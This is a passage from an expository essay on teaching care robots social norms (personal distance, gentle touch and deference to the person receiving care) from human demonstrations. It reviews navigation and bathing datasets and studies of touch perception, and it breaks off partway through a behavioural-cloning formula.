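| Social | 1.2 to 3.6 m | Acquaintances, colleagues, strangers with business to do |
| Public | Beyond 3.6 m | Speakers and their audiences |

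Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, cite a large study by Sorokowska and colleagues (2017), which found that people's preferred intimate, personal and social distances differ significantly by country, age and gender. A distance learned from students may therefore not suit a man in his eighties.

Personal space also depends on who is approaching and why. Koay, Syrdal and colleagues (2014) write in *Social Roles and Baseline Proxemic Preferences for a Domestic Service Robot* that, between people, personality has only a small effect compared with the situation and the relationship. Carers are unusual because their job takes them into the intimate zone of people they may have just met.

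### From a distance to a cost

A robot that plans its own route usually adds up the costs of the possible paths and takes the cheapest. The length of the path is one cost. To make the robot respect personal space, a programmer can add another that is high next to a person and falls away further out. One convenient shape is a hill centred on the person:

cost(d) = w × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is how close the robot passes, w is the height of the hill and σ is its width.

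Suppose a robot has to cross 6 m of open floor and a woman is standing halfway along its straight path. If the robot goes round her in two straight legs and passes at distance d, it travels 2√(9 + d²) metres. Passing at 1.2 m makes the trip about 0.46 m longer. If the Gaussian penalty for being near her has height w = 1.65 and width σ = 0.6 m, this distance minimises the sum of the path length and the penalty at the closest point.

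Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this calculation by inferring the costs from the recorded paths of people walking past one another. *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation* (Kartal, Kilic and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early system of this kind achieved reasonable results, but describes the approach as slow, because the learner has to solve the planning problem again every time it adjusts the costs.

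The personal-space penalty is a small example of reward ambiguity. A taller, narrower hill, with w at 2.76 and σ at 0.5, also makes 1.2 m the best distance on that floor. If everyone crosses the same floor and takes the optimal path, both hills fit the recordings equally well. But in a corridor where the robot can pass no further than 0.6 m away, the penalty for squeezing past is 1.00 with the wide hill and 1.34 with the narrow one. If another route adds 1.2 m, a robot with the wide hill squeezes past and a robot with the narrow one goes round. Recordings from corridors would therefore show which hill fits better.

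A fixed minimum distance is simpler than a hill, but it fails in crowds. Marpally and colleagues explain that a robot that must always keep that distance may find no permissible path and stop altogether, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

### Copying people who drive robots

Much recent work starts from SCAND, a dataset that Karnan and colleagues published in 2022. To create it, people steered robots by remote control through places full of pedestrians, driving in a way they considered socially acceptable. These motion demonstrations have an advantage over recordings of people walking because they show how pedestrians behave around a robot.

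Kartal and colleagues trained two learners on SCAND's outdoor recordings and tested them on held-out five-second clips. When humans drove the robot, its closest approach to anyone averaged 1.39 m. Behavioural cloning averaged 1.10 m and reached its goal in only 53% of tests. The researchers' own method, which predicts the robot's whole path and the crowd's movement together, averaged 1.28 m and reached its goal in 98% of tests. A suitable learner can therefore recover most of the human drivers' distance from the recordings. But the test is somewhat artificial, because the pedestrians in the clips were reacting to the original robot and could not react to the new one.

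Kartal and colleagues also ran simulations in a warehouse, using 160 demonstrations, and counted how often the robot entered Hall's zones. With their method, the robot came within 0.45 m of a pedestrian 0.09 times on average, compared with 0.26 for behavioural cloning. It still came within 1.2 m about once per run. The simulated pedestrians followed a rule that pushes them away from others, so some of the separation was due to their movements rather than the robot's.

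Song, Le and colleagues (2026) also trained on SCAND in *HUMAIN*. They scored each system by how far its planned path strayed from the human driver's, which makes the driver the standard for good social behaviour. Over three seconds, their system's path strayed by 0.58 m on average, against 0.75 m for the best competing system. That is respectable on a pavement, but it is more than the depth of Hall's intimate zone. A slow robot in a small room would presumably stray less, but it would need to stray much less to be safe beside a bed.

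Song and colleagues warn that SCAND may reflect the drivers' own preferences. If one driver gives children extra room and another hurries past them, a robot that copies both will learn something in between. Adding more drivers would average out these individual differences, but not a habit that all the drivers shared.

### Other countries, other corridors

ACME is the most varied dataset of this kind so far. Eight teams in the United States, Germany, Spain, Japan and Singapore recorded 29.35 hours of driving with seven robots, from knee-high robot dogs to a service robot 1.33 m tall. Overhead cameras at seven of the sites also recorded 43.5 hours of pedestrian movement.

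The clearest local difference was the side on which people passed. Pedestrians in Germany and the United States overwhelmingly passed on the right, while those in Japan and Singapore tended to pass on the left, though less so in narrow corridors. This is a convention in Bicchieri's sense, since people follow it mainly because others do. It is plainly visible in the movement data.

Distances differed less across countries than Sorokowska's results might suggest. In open spaces, the gap that people kept in front of them was similar everywhere, though slightly smaller in Germany and slightly larger in the United States. The building seems to have mattered more, because people accepted less room at their sides in corridors than in open spaces. Marpally and colleagues caution against attributing the differences in sideways distance to culture, since corridors with the same label varied in width.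 The comparison with Sorokowska is also loose, because her study concerned the distances people prefer for interaction, while most of the pedestrians in ACME were just trying to get past. Seven of the eight sites were university campuses and the other was a science museum, so the recordings probably include few frail older people.

Marpally and colleagues then tested how well existing models perform in the new places. ViNT and NoMaD, two general-purpose navigation models, were trained partly on SCAND. ViNT's predicted path ended 0.46 m from where the human driver went on SCAND and 0.85 m away on ACME. NoMaD's error rose from 0.79 m to 1.44 m. Five models that predict where pedestrians will walk also did worse on ACME than on the older recordings that researchers normally use. The most recent model's average error rose from 0.21 m to 0.31 m, or to 0.54 m counting only people who were moving.

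These results don't establish a failure to transfer norms between cultures. The navigation models' training data already included SCAND, and the models did about as badly on a third dataset, MuSoHu, as on ACME. The ACME robots also came closer to people. Marpally and colleagues do not split the navigation results by country, so a model's errors in a Tokyo museum could come from Japanese norms or from the crowd around the exhibits. They leave training culture-aware robots to future work.

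### Movement data and explicit labels

In *SocialNav*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer a way to distinguish between what a robot learns from movement and what it learns when people spell out the norm. They trained a navigation model on recordings from real robots, then added other sources of data one at a time. They tested each version in simulated copies of nine real places, including parks, streets and offices, with 20 routes in each.

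A run succeeds if the robot ends within 3 m of its goal after fewer than three collisions. The *distance compliance rate* is the share of the robot's path that lies on ground where pedestrians may walk, such as pavements and crossings. Failed runs score zero, so dividing this rate by the success rate gives the average compliance in successful runs, shown in the last column.

| Training | Success rate | Distance compliance rate | Compliance in successful runs |
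|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings from real robots | 65.0% | 58.0% | 89% |
| + paths from internet videos | 76.7% | 62.9% | 82% |
| + simulated paths | 82.2% | 69.8% | 85% |
| + annotations and written reasoning | 84.4% | 78.2% | 93% |
| + practice with rewards | 86.1% | 82.5% | 96% |
| Practice with rewards, but no annotations or reasoning | 80.0% | 68.1% | 85% |

The extra movement data seems to have mostly helped the robot reach its destination, while the annotations helped it learn where to walk. In successful runs, compliance fell from 89% to 85% as videos and simulated paths were added, and rose to 93% only with the annotations. This comparison is imperfect, since a better robot completes harder routes, where the pavement may be more difficult to follow. The overall compliance rate rose more with the videos and simulated paths (11.8 points together) than with the annotations and reasoning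 (8.4 points), but it counts failed runs as zero, so it also rises when the robot gets lost less often.

In the final stage of training, the robot practised in simulation and received a higher reward for keeping clear of forbidden areas. This raised compliance only when the annotations were used.

The annotations included 1.2 million images on which people had outlined where it is acceptable to walk. Guo and colleagues added these at the same time as 825,000 explanations of navigation decisions written by another AI model and a million general questions about pictures, so the results do not show which of the three helped. Some of the movement data also contained the norm explicitly, because a route planner generated the simulated paths on maps where people had already marked the walkways.

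The compliance rate measures whether the robot stays on acceptable ground, not how close it comes to people. A robot could pass very close to every pedestrian on the pavement and still score 100%. Indoors, the annotators treated all free floor as acceptable, so a robot on a hospital ward that stayed on open floor would have perfect compliance even if it stopped beside a sleeping patient with its arm over the pillow.

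### How close people let a robot come

A robot that copies human distances perfectly might still stand too close or too far away, because people may want a machine to keep a different distance than they accept from a person.

In *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*, Takayama and Pantofaru (2009) tested 30 people. They walked up to a robot, and it also approached them, either autonomously or under remote control. People who had experience with pets or robots accepted a smaller distance. When the robot's head pointed at their faces instead of their legs, women wanted more room and men wanted less.

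*Human-robot proxemics* (Mumm and Mutlu, 2011) also found that gaze can affect how far people stand from a robot. The researchers made a humanoid robot either likeable or dislikeable and had it look at people or look away. Participants who disliked the robot stood further back when it looked at them more. Those who liked it kept the same distance either way.

In *Social Roles*, the experiment closest to care, Koay and colleagues had a large service robot bring a bottle on its tray or a hat in its gripper to people seated on a sofa. The robot stopped 0.5 m or 1 m away, in front of them or to one side. Of the 19 participants who were new to robots, 18 found one of the 0.5 m positions most comfortable for the bottle, and 14 of those chose the side. For the hat, which they had to take from the gripper, 16 preferred 0.5 m, split fairly evenly between front and side. Another 11 people, who had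 spent nine weeks with other robots, also mostly chose the near position at the side.

Koay and colleagues explain these results by noting that people had to stretch or stand up to reach the bottle when the robot stopped at 1 m. The results therefore may not show that people welcome robots into their intimate zone. The volunteers were also young, with a median age under 27 in both groups, and an experimenter stood by with an emergency stop button.

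Usefulness also affects how far people prefer to stand from a robot during conversation. In *Robots Have Needs Too*, Mead and Matarić had 100 people give a robot instructions by speaking and pointing. For some participants, they secretly made the robot understand better at certain distances. Afterwards, those participants' preferred distance moved towards the one at which the robot seemed to understand them best.

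Mead and Matarić also collect average preferred distances from earlier studies:

- 0.25 to 0.52 m for comfort near a PR2, the robot that Takayama and Pantofaru used
- 0.49 to 0.71 m across a variety of robots and conditions
- 0.94 m for a conversation with a PR2
- 1.0 to 1.1 m and 1.7 to 1.8 m in two other studies

The listed distances range from Hall's intimate zone to his social zone, partly because studies ask different questions. Asking how close a robot can come before people feel uncomfortable gives a smaller distance than asking where it should stand for a chat. Neef, Zabel and colleagues (2023), in *What is Appropriate?*, also attribute varying estimates to differences between studies.

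These distances vary too much for a simple conversion from human distances to robot ones. Hantula, Ouellette and colleagues (2023), in *Proxemic Zones Differ between Humans and Mobile Robots*, showed people first-person videos of a human or a robot approaching, and found that viewers were more comfortable with the human. Yet the PR2 figures suggest that people will let a robot come as near as they would a close relative. Still, the right distance seems to depend on the same factors for robots as for people: familiarity, gaze, direction and what the visitor has come to do.

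A recording of a human carer may therefore teach a robot the pattern of personal distances but not the distances the robot itself should keep. Learning those requires recordings of a robot among people, as in SCAND and ACME, and even then the setup matters. Three of the ACME teams used a suitcase-shaped robot that a person holds by the handle, and Marpally and colleagues found that passers-by responded mainly to the person.

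### Inside the intimate zone

During the bed bath, the carer spends most of her time less than 0.46 m from the man, with her hands touching him. If a learning algorithm used these recordings to estimate a penalty for being near a person, the penalty would be zero, or the carer would even appear to seek closeness. A robot trained in corridors might keep so far from people that it never reached the bed. At a bedside, the norm covers how the carer approaches, what she says before she comes close, whether the man has agreed, and how soon she moves away again. It has little to do with distance, so both systems would miss it.

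A learner would need a way to identify the current stage of the visit. The ACME drivers marked the beginning and end of each run with a signal. Someone could similarly mark the moments in a care recording when the man agrees and when the washing stops. The learner could then fit a separate cost function to each stage. The penalty for closeness might be high before he agrees, low while she washes his arm (except directly over his face), and high again once the arm is dry.

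Recordings may reveal a good deal about when carers step back from a person. Suppose the carer steps back from the bed each time she wrings out the cloth, although she could save a second or two by leaning across the man to the basin. Under constraint inference, the unused shortcut would count as evidence that she avoids looming over him. But stepping back also protects her spine, a reason that doesn't apply to a robot. To find out which reason matters, a researcher could raise the bed until leaning over no longer hurts and see whether she still steps back.

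### A person who cannot step back

Imagine that a robot with a wheeled base and one arm comes to wash the man instead. He is lying on his back with a broken hip, and the far side of the bed is against a wall.

In a corridor, the pedestrian and the robot both affect the distance between them. A pedestrian who is wary of the robot steps aside, and the distance the cameras measure includes that step. In Mead and Matarić's experiment, participants had to stay where they were, but they could stop the robot by saying "stop". The man can't step aside, and he may be too drowsy or too polite to say anything. If he stays silent, the robot alone sets the distance, so the measurement doesn't show whether he welcomes the approach or dreads it. Any difference shows in his face, his voice or the way he grips the blanket.

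The robot's speed determines how long he has to object. Mead and Matarić limited their robot to 0.3 m/s, which they say people find acceptable. At that speed, a robot takes five seconds to move from 2 m away to 0.5 m away. At 1 m/s, roughly a walking pace, it takes 1.5 seconds. Someone who is hard of hearing or has just woken up could easily need more than five seconds to work out what is happening, so slowing down is not enough. The robot could also stop at the foot of the bed, where he can see it without turning his head, say what it has come to do and wait for an answer.

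At two of the ACME sites, the remote drivers could make the robot say "Excuse me", "Please give way" or "Attention, robot here". They used the first two when people blocked the way or the robot had to pass close by, and the third at places such as blind corners or near people looking at their phones. From these announcements, a robot could learn when people need a warning. However, all three phrases are meant to make people notice the robot or get out of its way, whereas the man needs to hear something he can say no to.

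Lights are a weaker form of announcement. Koay's robot flashed yellow when it drove and red when it moved its arm. Most of the newcomers guessed that the lights were some kind of alert, but they recalled which colour meant what no better than chance.

The direction of approach would need new evidence as well. Koay's seated volunteers liked the tray to come from the side, and Hantula's viewers also preferred a side approach. But a man lying flat looks at the ceiling, so a robot beside him is at the edge of his vision. Because the other side of the bed is against the wall, the robot also stands between him and the door.

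The distance between a robot and a person also depends on which part of the robot is measured. When the base of Koay's robot stopped at 0.5 m, its tray or arm was already inside the intimate zone. Kartal's system represents the robot and each pedestrian as single points on the floor. That is good enough for a pavement, but at a bedside the arm may move towards the person while the wheels stay still. The robot needs one rule for where it parks and another for how its gripper approaches the person. Motion capture of carers could help with both, because it records the path of the hand separately from the position of the feet.

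A woman in a wheelchair can move away if the brakes are off and she can turn the wheels. A robot that parks directly in front of her takes away much of that freedom, even at Hall's "social" distance. Carers often come up behind a wheelchair because the handles are there, but they talk as they approach, in a voice she knows. A robot that copied only the path from their demonstrations would arrive behind her unannounced.

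In pedestrian recordings, people step back when someone comes too close. These two people need this too, but a robot would have to step back for them. It could, for example, retreat from 0.5 m to 1 m after finishing one arm and before starting the other. At 0.3 m/s, that takes less than two seconds each way and gives the man a moment without the robot leaning over him.

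## Gentleness

When the carer washes the man, he expects her to touch him gently. The word covers at least three things. One is low force, as when the cloth rests lightly on his skin. Another is manner, which includes how fast her hand moves, how suddenly it starts and stops, and how smoothly it travels. The third is the meaning he gives the touch, such as kindness, routine or impatience. Force alone doesn't determine whether a touch is gentle. A carer can use a good deal of force to roll him onto his side and still be gentle, while flicking a cloth across his face isn't gentle even though it takes hardly any force.

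Pressure sensors can record the force of a caregiver's touch, and cameras can record its manner. But the meaning of the touch depends partly on the caregiver's face and voice, and on what the person receiving care believes the caregiver is doing, so a recording of the caregiver's hands may leave it out entirely.

### How hard carers press

Two recent datasets measure force during bathing. *OpenRoboCare* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses sensors on the body being washed. *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues, 2026) uses sensors on the carer's hands.

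| | OpenRoboCare | Carnegie Mellon dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Carers | 21 occupational therapists, 19 of them final-year students | 3 clinicians with experience of assisted bathing |
| People receiving care | 2 manikins | 6 able-bodied volunteers aged 22 to 31 |
| Recordings | 315 sessions of 15 tasks, 19.8 hours | 128 captures of bathing, about 36 minutes |
| Force sensors | 44 fabric pads on each manikin | 65 pads in each glove |
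| Force readings per second | 60 | 10 |
| Motion-capture readings per second | 150 | 120 |

In OpenRoboCare, each of the 21 therapists did every task once: a sponge bath, a bedpan, hair-brushing, two transfers between bed and wheelchair in a sling, and ten kinds of dressing and undressing. The paper reports 31,185 samples, a figure reached by multiplying the numbers of sensor types, tasks, therapists and hours, but the dataset contains only 21 demonstrations of bathing someone.

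Liang and colleagues report contact forces of about 0.1 to 2 N in gentle tasks such as bathing, and more than 20 to 30 N when repositioning or turning the body. (A newton is roughly the weight of a small apple.) A robot limited to 2 N to keep it gentle could wash a person's back but could not turn the person over to reach it.

Turning someone can be gentle even when it takes force. In one technique, the therapist bends the person's far knee and presses on it, so that the pelvis rolls first, then the upper body, shoulders and head. The roll is slow and controlled, which helps people who get dizzy easily. A force reading of 25 N is therefore hard to judge without knowing what the carer is doing. OpenRoboCare has some of that information, because the therapists described their actions aloud as they worked and then divided the recordings into labelled steps. A learner can use the labels to tell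 whether the 25 N belongs to a turn or a wash.

The bathing figures need some caution. The researchers had told the therapists to pat the skin gently, as they would with a real person, so their light touch was partly a result of that instruction. Each pad covers about 50 square inches on average, or a square about 18 cm on a side. A fingertip and a flat palm pressing with the same 2 N could therefore produce similar readings, although the fingertip concentrates the force on perhaps a hundredth as much skin. The pads respond reliably to pressures between 0.05 and 3 N/cm², but 2 N spread evenly over a 50 cm² sponge is only 0.04 N/cm², so the lightest strokes may have been at the edge of what the pads could measure. The repositioning figures depend on the weight of the manikins. The male manikin weighs 68 kg, but the female weighs only 17 kg, about as much as a young child.

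The bruise on the man's arm exposes a more serious gap. When the cloth reached it, he stiffened and the carer eased off. A learner could represent her response like this:

force = a − b × r

Here r is how much he stiffens, a is the force she normally uses, and b is how much she eases off in response. A manikin cannot stiffen, so r is always zero. Every recording therefore fits b = 0, which describes a carer who ignores pain, as well as it fits any larger value. As with the baths in the cold room, more recordings of the same kind would not show which value is right.

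Lakshmipathy and colleagues recorded clinicians using a wet wipe to wash seated volunteers, who could react, as they would wash a patient. The clinicians washed most areas with both mild and strong pressure, and decided for themselves what those words meant. They washed the face only mildly because it is sensitive, and even the list of recordings shows this small norm.

The gloves worked worst for the mild washes. The signals were largely indistinguishable from noise for every clinician and body part, and several fell below 0.04 N, the smallest force the gloves can detect. A learner might be unable to tell a very light stroke from a hand hovering over the skin. Lakshmipathy and colleagues recommend either using more sensitive hardware or concentrating on strong pressure. The second option would give cleaner data but leave out much of the touch that a care robot most needs to learn.

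Even clear pressure readings can mislead, because some of the pressure on the thumb came from gripping the wipe. A falling reading could mean that the hand had left the skin or only that it was pressing less. When the clinicians used both hands, most of the high readings came from the hand steadying the body rather than the hand wiping it. A robot that learned from the average of the two gloves would therefore wipe too hard and hold too loosely.

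The volunteers moved a lot, partly in response to the washing, and markers on their bodies recorded the movement. In principle, the dataset could show how clinicians adjust to the person they are washing. But healthy young adults give clinicians few reasons to use less pressure. The gloves also take only ten readings a second, so a flinch lasting a fifth of a second would span about two readings.

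### Replaying a clinician's touch

Lakshmipathy and colleagues also had a robot arm with a soft artificial hand repeat a recorded back wash on a mannequin. They first tried open-loop control, in which the robot follows a precomputed path without adjusting to what it touches. For most of the run, the total pressure was much higher than the clinician's, and the mannequin visibly shook.

The trouble came from small geometric errors in the digital model of the mannequin, which the researchers had used to compute the path. If the path runs slightly inside the real surface, the arm pushes until the hand or the surface yields. If the two together resist with 1 N per millimetre, a 5 mm error adds 5 N, more than twice the top of the bathing range in OpenRoboCare.

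Errors of that size are hard to avoid. In a sample of the reconstructed human recordings, glove pads that were touching skin typically appeared about half a centimetre away from it. The researchers had already improved on a standard method, which left a gap of 1.7 cm. An error of half a centimetre could turn a wipe into a shove, even though nobody would notice it on a video of a bath.

The researchers then fitted the robot's hand with the same kind of glove and used closed-loop control to correct its movements as it went. At each step, the software adds up the readings from all the pads and compares the total with the clinician's total at the same point in the recording. If the robot's total is too low, the arm moves towards the body, and if it is too high, the arm moves away. The arm oscillated when it had to match the clinician's total exactly, so the researchers allowed some tolerance.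 With these corrections, the mannequin barely shook. The robot's pressure followed the rise and fall of the clinician's reasonably well, though over a narrower range.

The total force does not show where the pressure falls. Suppose the clinician's flat hand presses 40 of the 65 pads with 0.05 N each, which makes 2 N. A robot hand that presses two pads with 1 N each has the same total, so the controller makes no correction, but the person being washed would feel two knuckles instead of a palm. The median reading would distinguish them, because it is 0.05 N for the palm and zero for the knuckles. In the experiment, the robot's median readings differed from the clinician's, and the researchers accept this mismatch as a drawback of controlling only the total.

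Trying to match a total can even make the touch rougher. Friction sometimes curled the robot's fingers under as it wiped. The curled fingers could not produce the target reading, so the controller kept driving the arm into the mannequin. The researchers added a time limit, after which the controller stops the attempt. The problem did not occur under open-loop control, because the arm kept moving regardless of the reading and the soft fingers could recover.

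The gloves also cannot separate pressing from dragging. Suppose a cloth presses on the skin with 2 N. If it is wet and slippery, with a friction coefficient of 0.2, it drags the skin sideways with 0.4 N. If it has dried out and the coefficient is 0.8, the drag is 1.6 N. A controller that matched only the pressure would apply the same 2 N in both cases, even though the dry cloth could hurt someone with fragile skin.

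This problem is probably worse in dressing, because a sleeve caught on an elbow pulls the arm instead of pressing on it. Over 90% of the therapists in OpenRoboCare put the sleeves on first when dressing the manikin in a T-shirt or vest, which Liang and colleagues attribute to better control over the limbs. A robot could copy that order from video without learning how hard the cloth was pulling.

A cruder way to control force is to set a limit, based on a safety standard or the designer's judgement. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a caregiving system that makes an emergency stop when the measured force exceeds a preset threshold. Such limits prevent injury but do not make a touch gentle.

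The system also generates rules to suit the situation, such as keeping a wet sponge away from electrical devices. Those rules can govern distance, region, orientation and speed, but not force, so a robot could satisfy all of them and still scrub someone too hard. Wu and colleagues tested feeding and meal preparation on real robots, but bathing only in simulation. In simulated bed baths, the robot satisfied all its rules 65.9% of the time, compared with 96.1% when it fed someone who was watching television. Perfect information about the scene raised the figure for bed baths only to 73.5%.

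Neither system learns a general skill of washing gently from demonstrations. The Carnegie Mellon robot replays one recording and corrects it. Wu and colleagues did not compare their system with learning-based ones because they consider those too immature for physical care, given how little data there is. Lakshmipathy and colleagues note that researchers have trained robots on recordings from force-sensing gloves, but that earlier bathing robots relied on best-practice guidelines or on measures such as the percentage of debris removed. Judging a robot by how much debris it removes rewards pressing harder.

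### The manner of a movement

The psychiatrist Daniel Stern used the term *vitality forms* for how people perform an action, as opposed to what they do or why. Two people can offer someone an apple, one gently and one rudely, and the apple ends up in the same place. If the difference is in the movement, motion capture can record it and a robot might be able to reproduce it.

In *How attitudes generated by humanoid robots shape human brain activity*, Di Cesare, Vannucci and colleagues (2020) tested this with iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child. In each of two brain-imaging experiments, 16 people watched videos of a person or the robot offering objects. The researchers focused on the dorso-central insula, a region that had responded to gentle and rude actions in earlier studies.

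In the first experiment, the robot moved either slowly or fast, and its speed varied along curves as it does in human movement. The region responded to the human actor but not to the robot. For the second experiment, the researchers recorded an actress making gentle and rude movements and had the robot replay them. This time the region also responded to the robot, and the researchers found no significant difference between robot and human.

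This is encouraging for teaching by demonstration. Changing the robot's speed was not enough, even though the researchers had adjusted the videos so that its peak speed was similar to the actor's. Replaying a person's movement seems to have added something that changing the speed did not.

But the evidence has weaknesses. Neither experiment found a significantly stronger response in that region to the robot's gentle or rude movements than to its jerky control movements. The second experiment put a shirt on the robot but also used different participants. A response in the insula also does not establish that anyone found the robot gentle.

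In *The influence of vitality forms on action perception and motor response* (Lombardi, Zenzeri and colleagues, 2021), eighteen young adults held a robotic handle that moved their arm as an actor had moved it, either gently (10 cm, over three seconds) or rudely (22 cm, in 0.8 seconds). When they moved the handle themselves, as if passing an object to someone, they moved faster and further after the rude movement. A voice saying "give me" gently or rudely had a similar effect, so the participants were not simply copying the movement.

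This effect could be useful because the other person's behaviour gives some evidence of how gently they were treated. If a carer lifts the man's arm roughly, his next movement may be quicker and larger, and motion capture of both people could record it. The experiment does not show whether this happens with someone who is old, weak or in pain.

Force can also differ in manner, meaning how it rises and falls over time. In *The neural bases of tactile vitality forms*, Rizzolatti, D'Alessio and colleagues (2021) scanned the brains of 15 people while an experimenter shook their hands gently, neutrally or aggressively. Sensors recorded the activity of the experimenter's forearm muscles, which did not differ significantly in overall intensity between gentle and neutral handshakes but followed a different curve over time. The dorso-central insula responded more strongly to gentle handshakes than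 to neutral ones. This comparison is imperfect because participants saw a happy face during gentle handshakes and a neutral face during neutral ones. The researchers subtracted the response to faces alone, but a face and a handshake may also have a joint effect.

A robot that follows a clinician's pressure from moment to moment should preserve some of this timing. But the Carnegie Mellon gloves take a reading only every tenth of a second. A hand that reaches 2 N in 0.02 seconds may produce the same readings as one that takes 0.1 seconds, even though the faster one would feel more like a slap.

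The robot's speed was a bigger departure from the clinician's manner. Lakshmipathy and colleagues ran the replay at a twentieth of the original speed, so the average capture, which lasts about 17 seconds, would take more than five minutes. They also found that the usual method of copying the wrist's path worked poorly, partly because the robot arm could not reach as freely, so they copied the points of contact on the body instead. The iCub researchers, whose robot did not touch anyone, had avoided this problem by choosing an actress whose proportions matched the robot's.

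### Slower is not always gentler

Slowing a robot down makes it safer, but not necessarily more pleasant to be touched by. People usually rate strokes at middle speeds as more pleasant than slower or faster ones. *CT-optimized skin stroking delivered by hand or robot is comparable* (2013) reports the highest ratings at 3 cm/s, a speed that strongly activates nerve fibres called CT fibres. Participants rated strokes by a person and by a robot as similarly pleasant, whether or not they knew which was which. *Touch perceptions across skin sites* (2014) also found that people tended to prefer the middle speeds.

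If a clinician wipes someone's back at 6 cm/s, a robot moving at a twentieth of that speed would wipe at 0.3 cm/s. In *Affective touch topography and body image* (2021), people found strokes at 0.3 cm/s less pleasant than at 3 cm/s, and no more pleasant than at 30 cm/s. These experiments tested stroking rather than washing, and washing someone entirely at 3 cm/s would take a very long time. Slowness can also do harm in other tasks. The therapists in OpenRoboCare kept people in the sling as briefly as they could, to limit discomfort and physical stress.

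The best speed also depends on the part of the body and on the person. In *Affective touch topography*, strokes at 3 cm/s were less pleasant on the abdomen than on the palm, face, back or forearm. *Caressed by music* (2023) found that the speed people liked best averaged 5 cm/s, with a standard deviation of 2.57 cm/s. If the preferences are roughly bell-shaped, about a third of people prefer a speed below 2.4 cm/s or above 7.6 cm/s.

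When participants in the same study did the stroking themselves, they averaged 7.8 cm/s, more than 50% faster than the speed they liked to receive. The correlation between the two speeds was 0.35, so the speed at which someone strokes accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the speed they like. A robot trained on these demonstrations would learn how people give touch, and would stroke too fast for many recipients. To correct this, someone would have to record how the recipients rated each stroke.

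### What the touch means to the person

Rizzolatti and colleagues ran a second handshake experiment in which every handshake was neutral and only the face on the screen changed. The dorso-central insula responded more strongly when the face was angry than when it was happy or neutral. The muscle recordings showed no significant difference between the handshakes. A robot trained only on the experimenter's hand could not learn that the face had changed.

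Beliefs about the other person can have a similar effect. *The social and personality neuroscience of empathy for pain and touch* (2013), a review, describes an experiment in which people's brains responded differently to the same stroking touch depending on whether they believed a man or a woman was touching them.

A robot's facial expression can also change how people interpret a gentle movement. In *Humanoid facial expressions as a tool to study human behaviour*, Lombardi, Sciutti and colleagues (2024) had the robot iCub hold out its hand for a ball, using gentle and rude movements copied from an actor. Lights on its face formed a happy or an angry expression. When the robot moved gently with an angry face, participants mostly described it as angry and later reported feeling threatened.

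The participants' actions were less one-sided. When they passed the ball, the robot's movement affected their peak speed much more than its expression did. The manner of a movement therefore still matters when the face contradicts it. However, a carer who touches the man softly while scowling at the clock may be demonstrating rudeness, and a glove would record only the soft touch.

People's response to a touch also depends on its purpose. *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver* (Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo, 2022) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which a robotic nurse called Cody wiped people's forearms. The robot told some of them that it was cleaning their arm and spoke words of comfort to the others. The movement was the same, but people responded more favourably to being cleaned. Ten of the 28 people the robot comforted would have preferred not to be touched, compared with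 one of the 28 it cleaned.

People in that experiment also responded less favourably when the robot spoke before touching them rather than after, possibly because the voice startled them. The robot never asked whether they minded being touched, so this result is not a good reason to wash people without speaking to them first.

Mazursky and colleagues then ran their own online experiment, in which 163 people watched videos of a robot taking a patient's temperature and comforting him about his migraines. Some participants saw versions in which the robot touched the patient, holding his wrist to take his temperature and patting his arm to comfort him. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated how appropriate the touch was at 7.32 for taking his temperature and 4.50 for comforting him. Several called the comforting touch "creepy".

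These results are weaker evidence about gentleness than the Cody results. Nobody in the study felt the touch, and the movement differed along with the purpose, since the robot held a wrist in one case and patted an arm in the other. Participants also rated the quality of care slightly higher for the temperature check overall, including the versions without touch. Some of their preference may therefore have been for a robot that takes temperatures over one that offers sympathy.

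The effect of the robot's tone of voice depended on its appearance. Half the participants saw Nao, a small humanoid, and half saw Stretch, a machine with a single arm. When Nao spoke sympathetically, people found it more competent and less discomforting than when it spoke seriously. The opposite was true of Stretch. A human carer's soothing tone might therefore be wrong for a robot arm, even if the robot could reproduce it perfectly.

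These studies suggest that a robot washing the man in the bed should make its purpose obvious and give him comforting pats only if he wants them. Recordings could help robots make their purpose clear, because carers often say what they are doing. The narration in OpenRoboCare is a start, although the therapists were speaking for the recording, not to someone who needed reassurance.

Learning how a touch feels requires asking the person who receives it. In the Carnegie Mellon dataset, the clinicians supplied the labels "mild" and "strong", so the labels show what the clinicians intended. If the volunteers had also rated each wash, a learner could compare their ratings with the labels and find out when a touch meant to be mild did not feel mild.

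## Deference to the person receiving care

Deference means letting the wishes of the person receiving care determine whether, when and how the carer helps. For example, a carer might wait for a man to nod before folding back his blanket.

Deference means respecting a person's wishes about his own care, which is different from obeying his orders. A man may be too tired to give instructions and still have wishes about how someone washes him. He may also tell the carer to do something unrelated to his care, such as wake his neighbour, and she can refuse while still deferring to him.

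Deference also differs from politeness, because a carer defers only if a refusal would change what she does next. Stegner and Mutlu observed carers politely asking permission even for tasks that residents could not refuse. A robot that played "Is that all right?" before every stroke and then carried on whatever the answer would also be polite without deferring to the person.

Formal consent is an agreement, often given in advance, by someone with the legal capacity to make it. The man may have signed a care plan that includes a daily wash, but he may not want one now, while his breakfast is getting cold.

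Many people who need help with washing have dementia and cannot give legal consent. They can still give assent by showing, in words or behaviour, that they are willing to go on. For *Nurturing Attentiveness*, Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues (2024) filmed personal care for people with advanced dementia in England. If someone lacked the capacity to consent, a relative or close friend advised on whether that person would have wanted to take part. The researcher then sought the person's own permission or assent before each recording. In one film, a carer holds out a toothbrush and asks a resident to brush. The resident says "oh dear", asks "Do what?" and starts brushing after the carer offers some reassurance and mimes the action. The resident is plainly willing by the end, though no single moment in the exchange amounts to a yes.

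### A policy that depends on the answer

A sensor can measure distance or force at a single instant, but not deference, which is a relation between one person's signal and the other's response. So no movement is deferential in itself. When a carer washing a man's arm lifts the cloth, she may be deferring to him because he has just said "enough", or she may have stopped because the arm is clean.

A robot that defers therefore needs a policy of the form π(a | s, c), the probability of action a given the situation s and the care recipient's signal c. Suppose the signal can be "yes", "no" or nothing. Behavioural cloning typically looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable, by minimising

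loss = − Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ, cᵢ)

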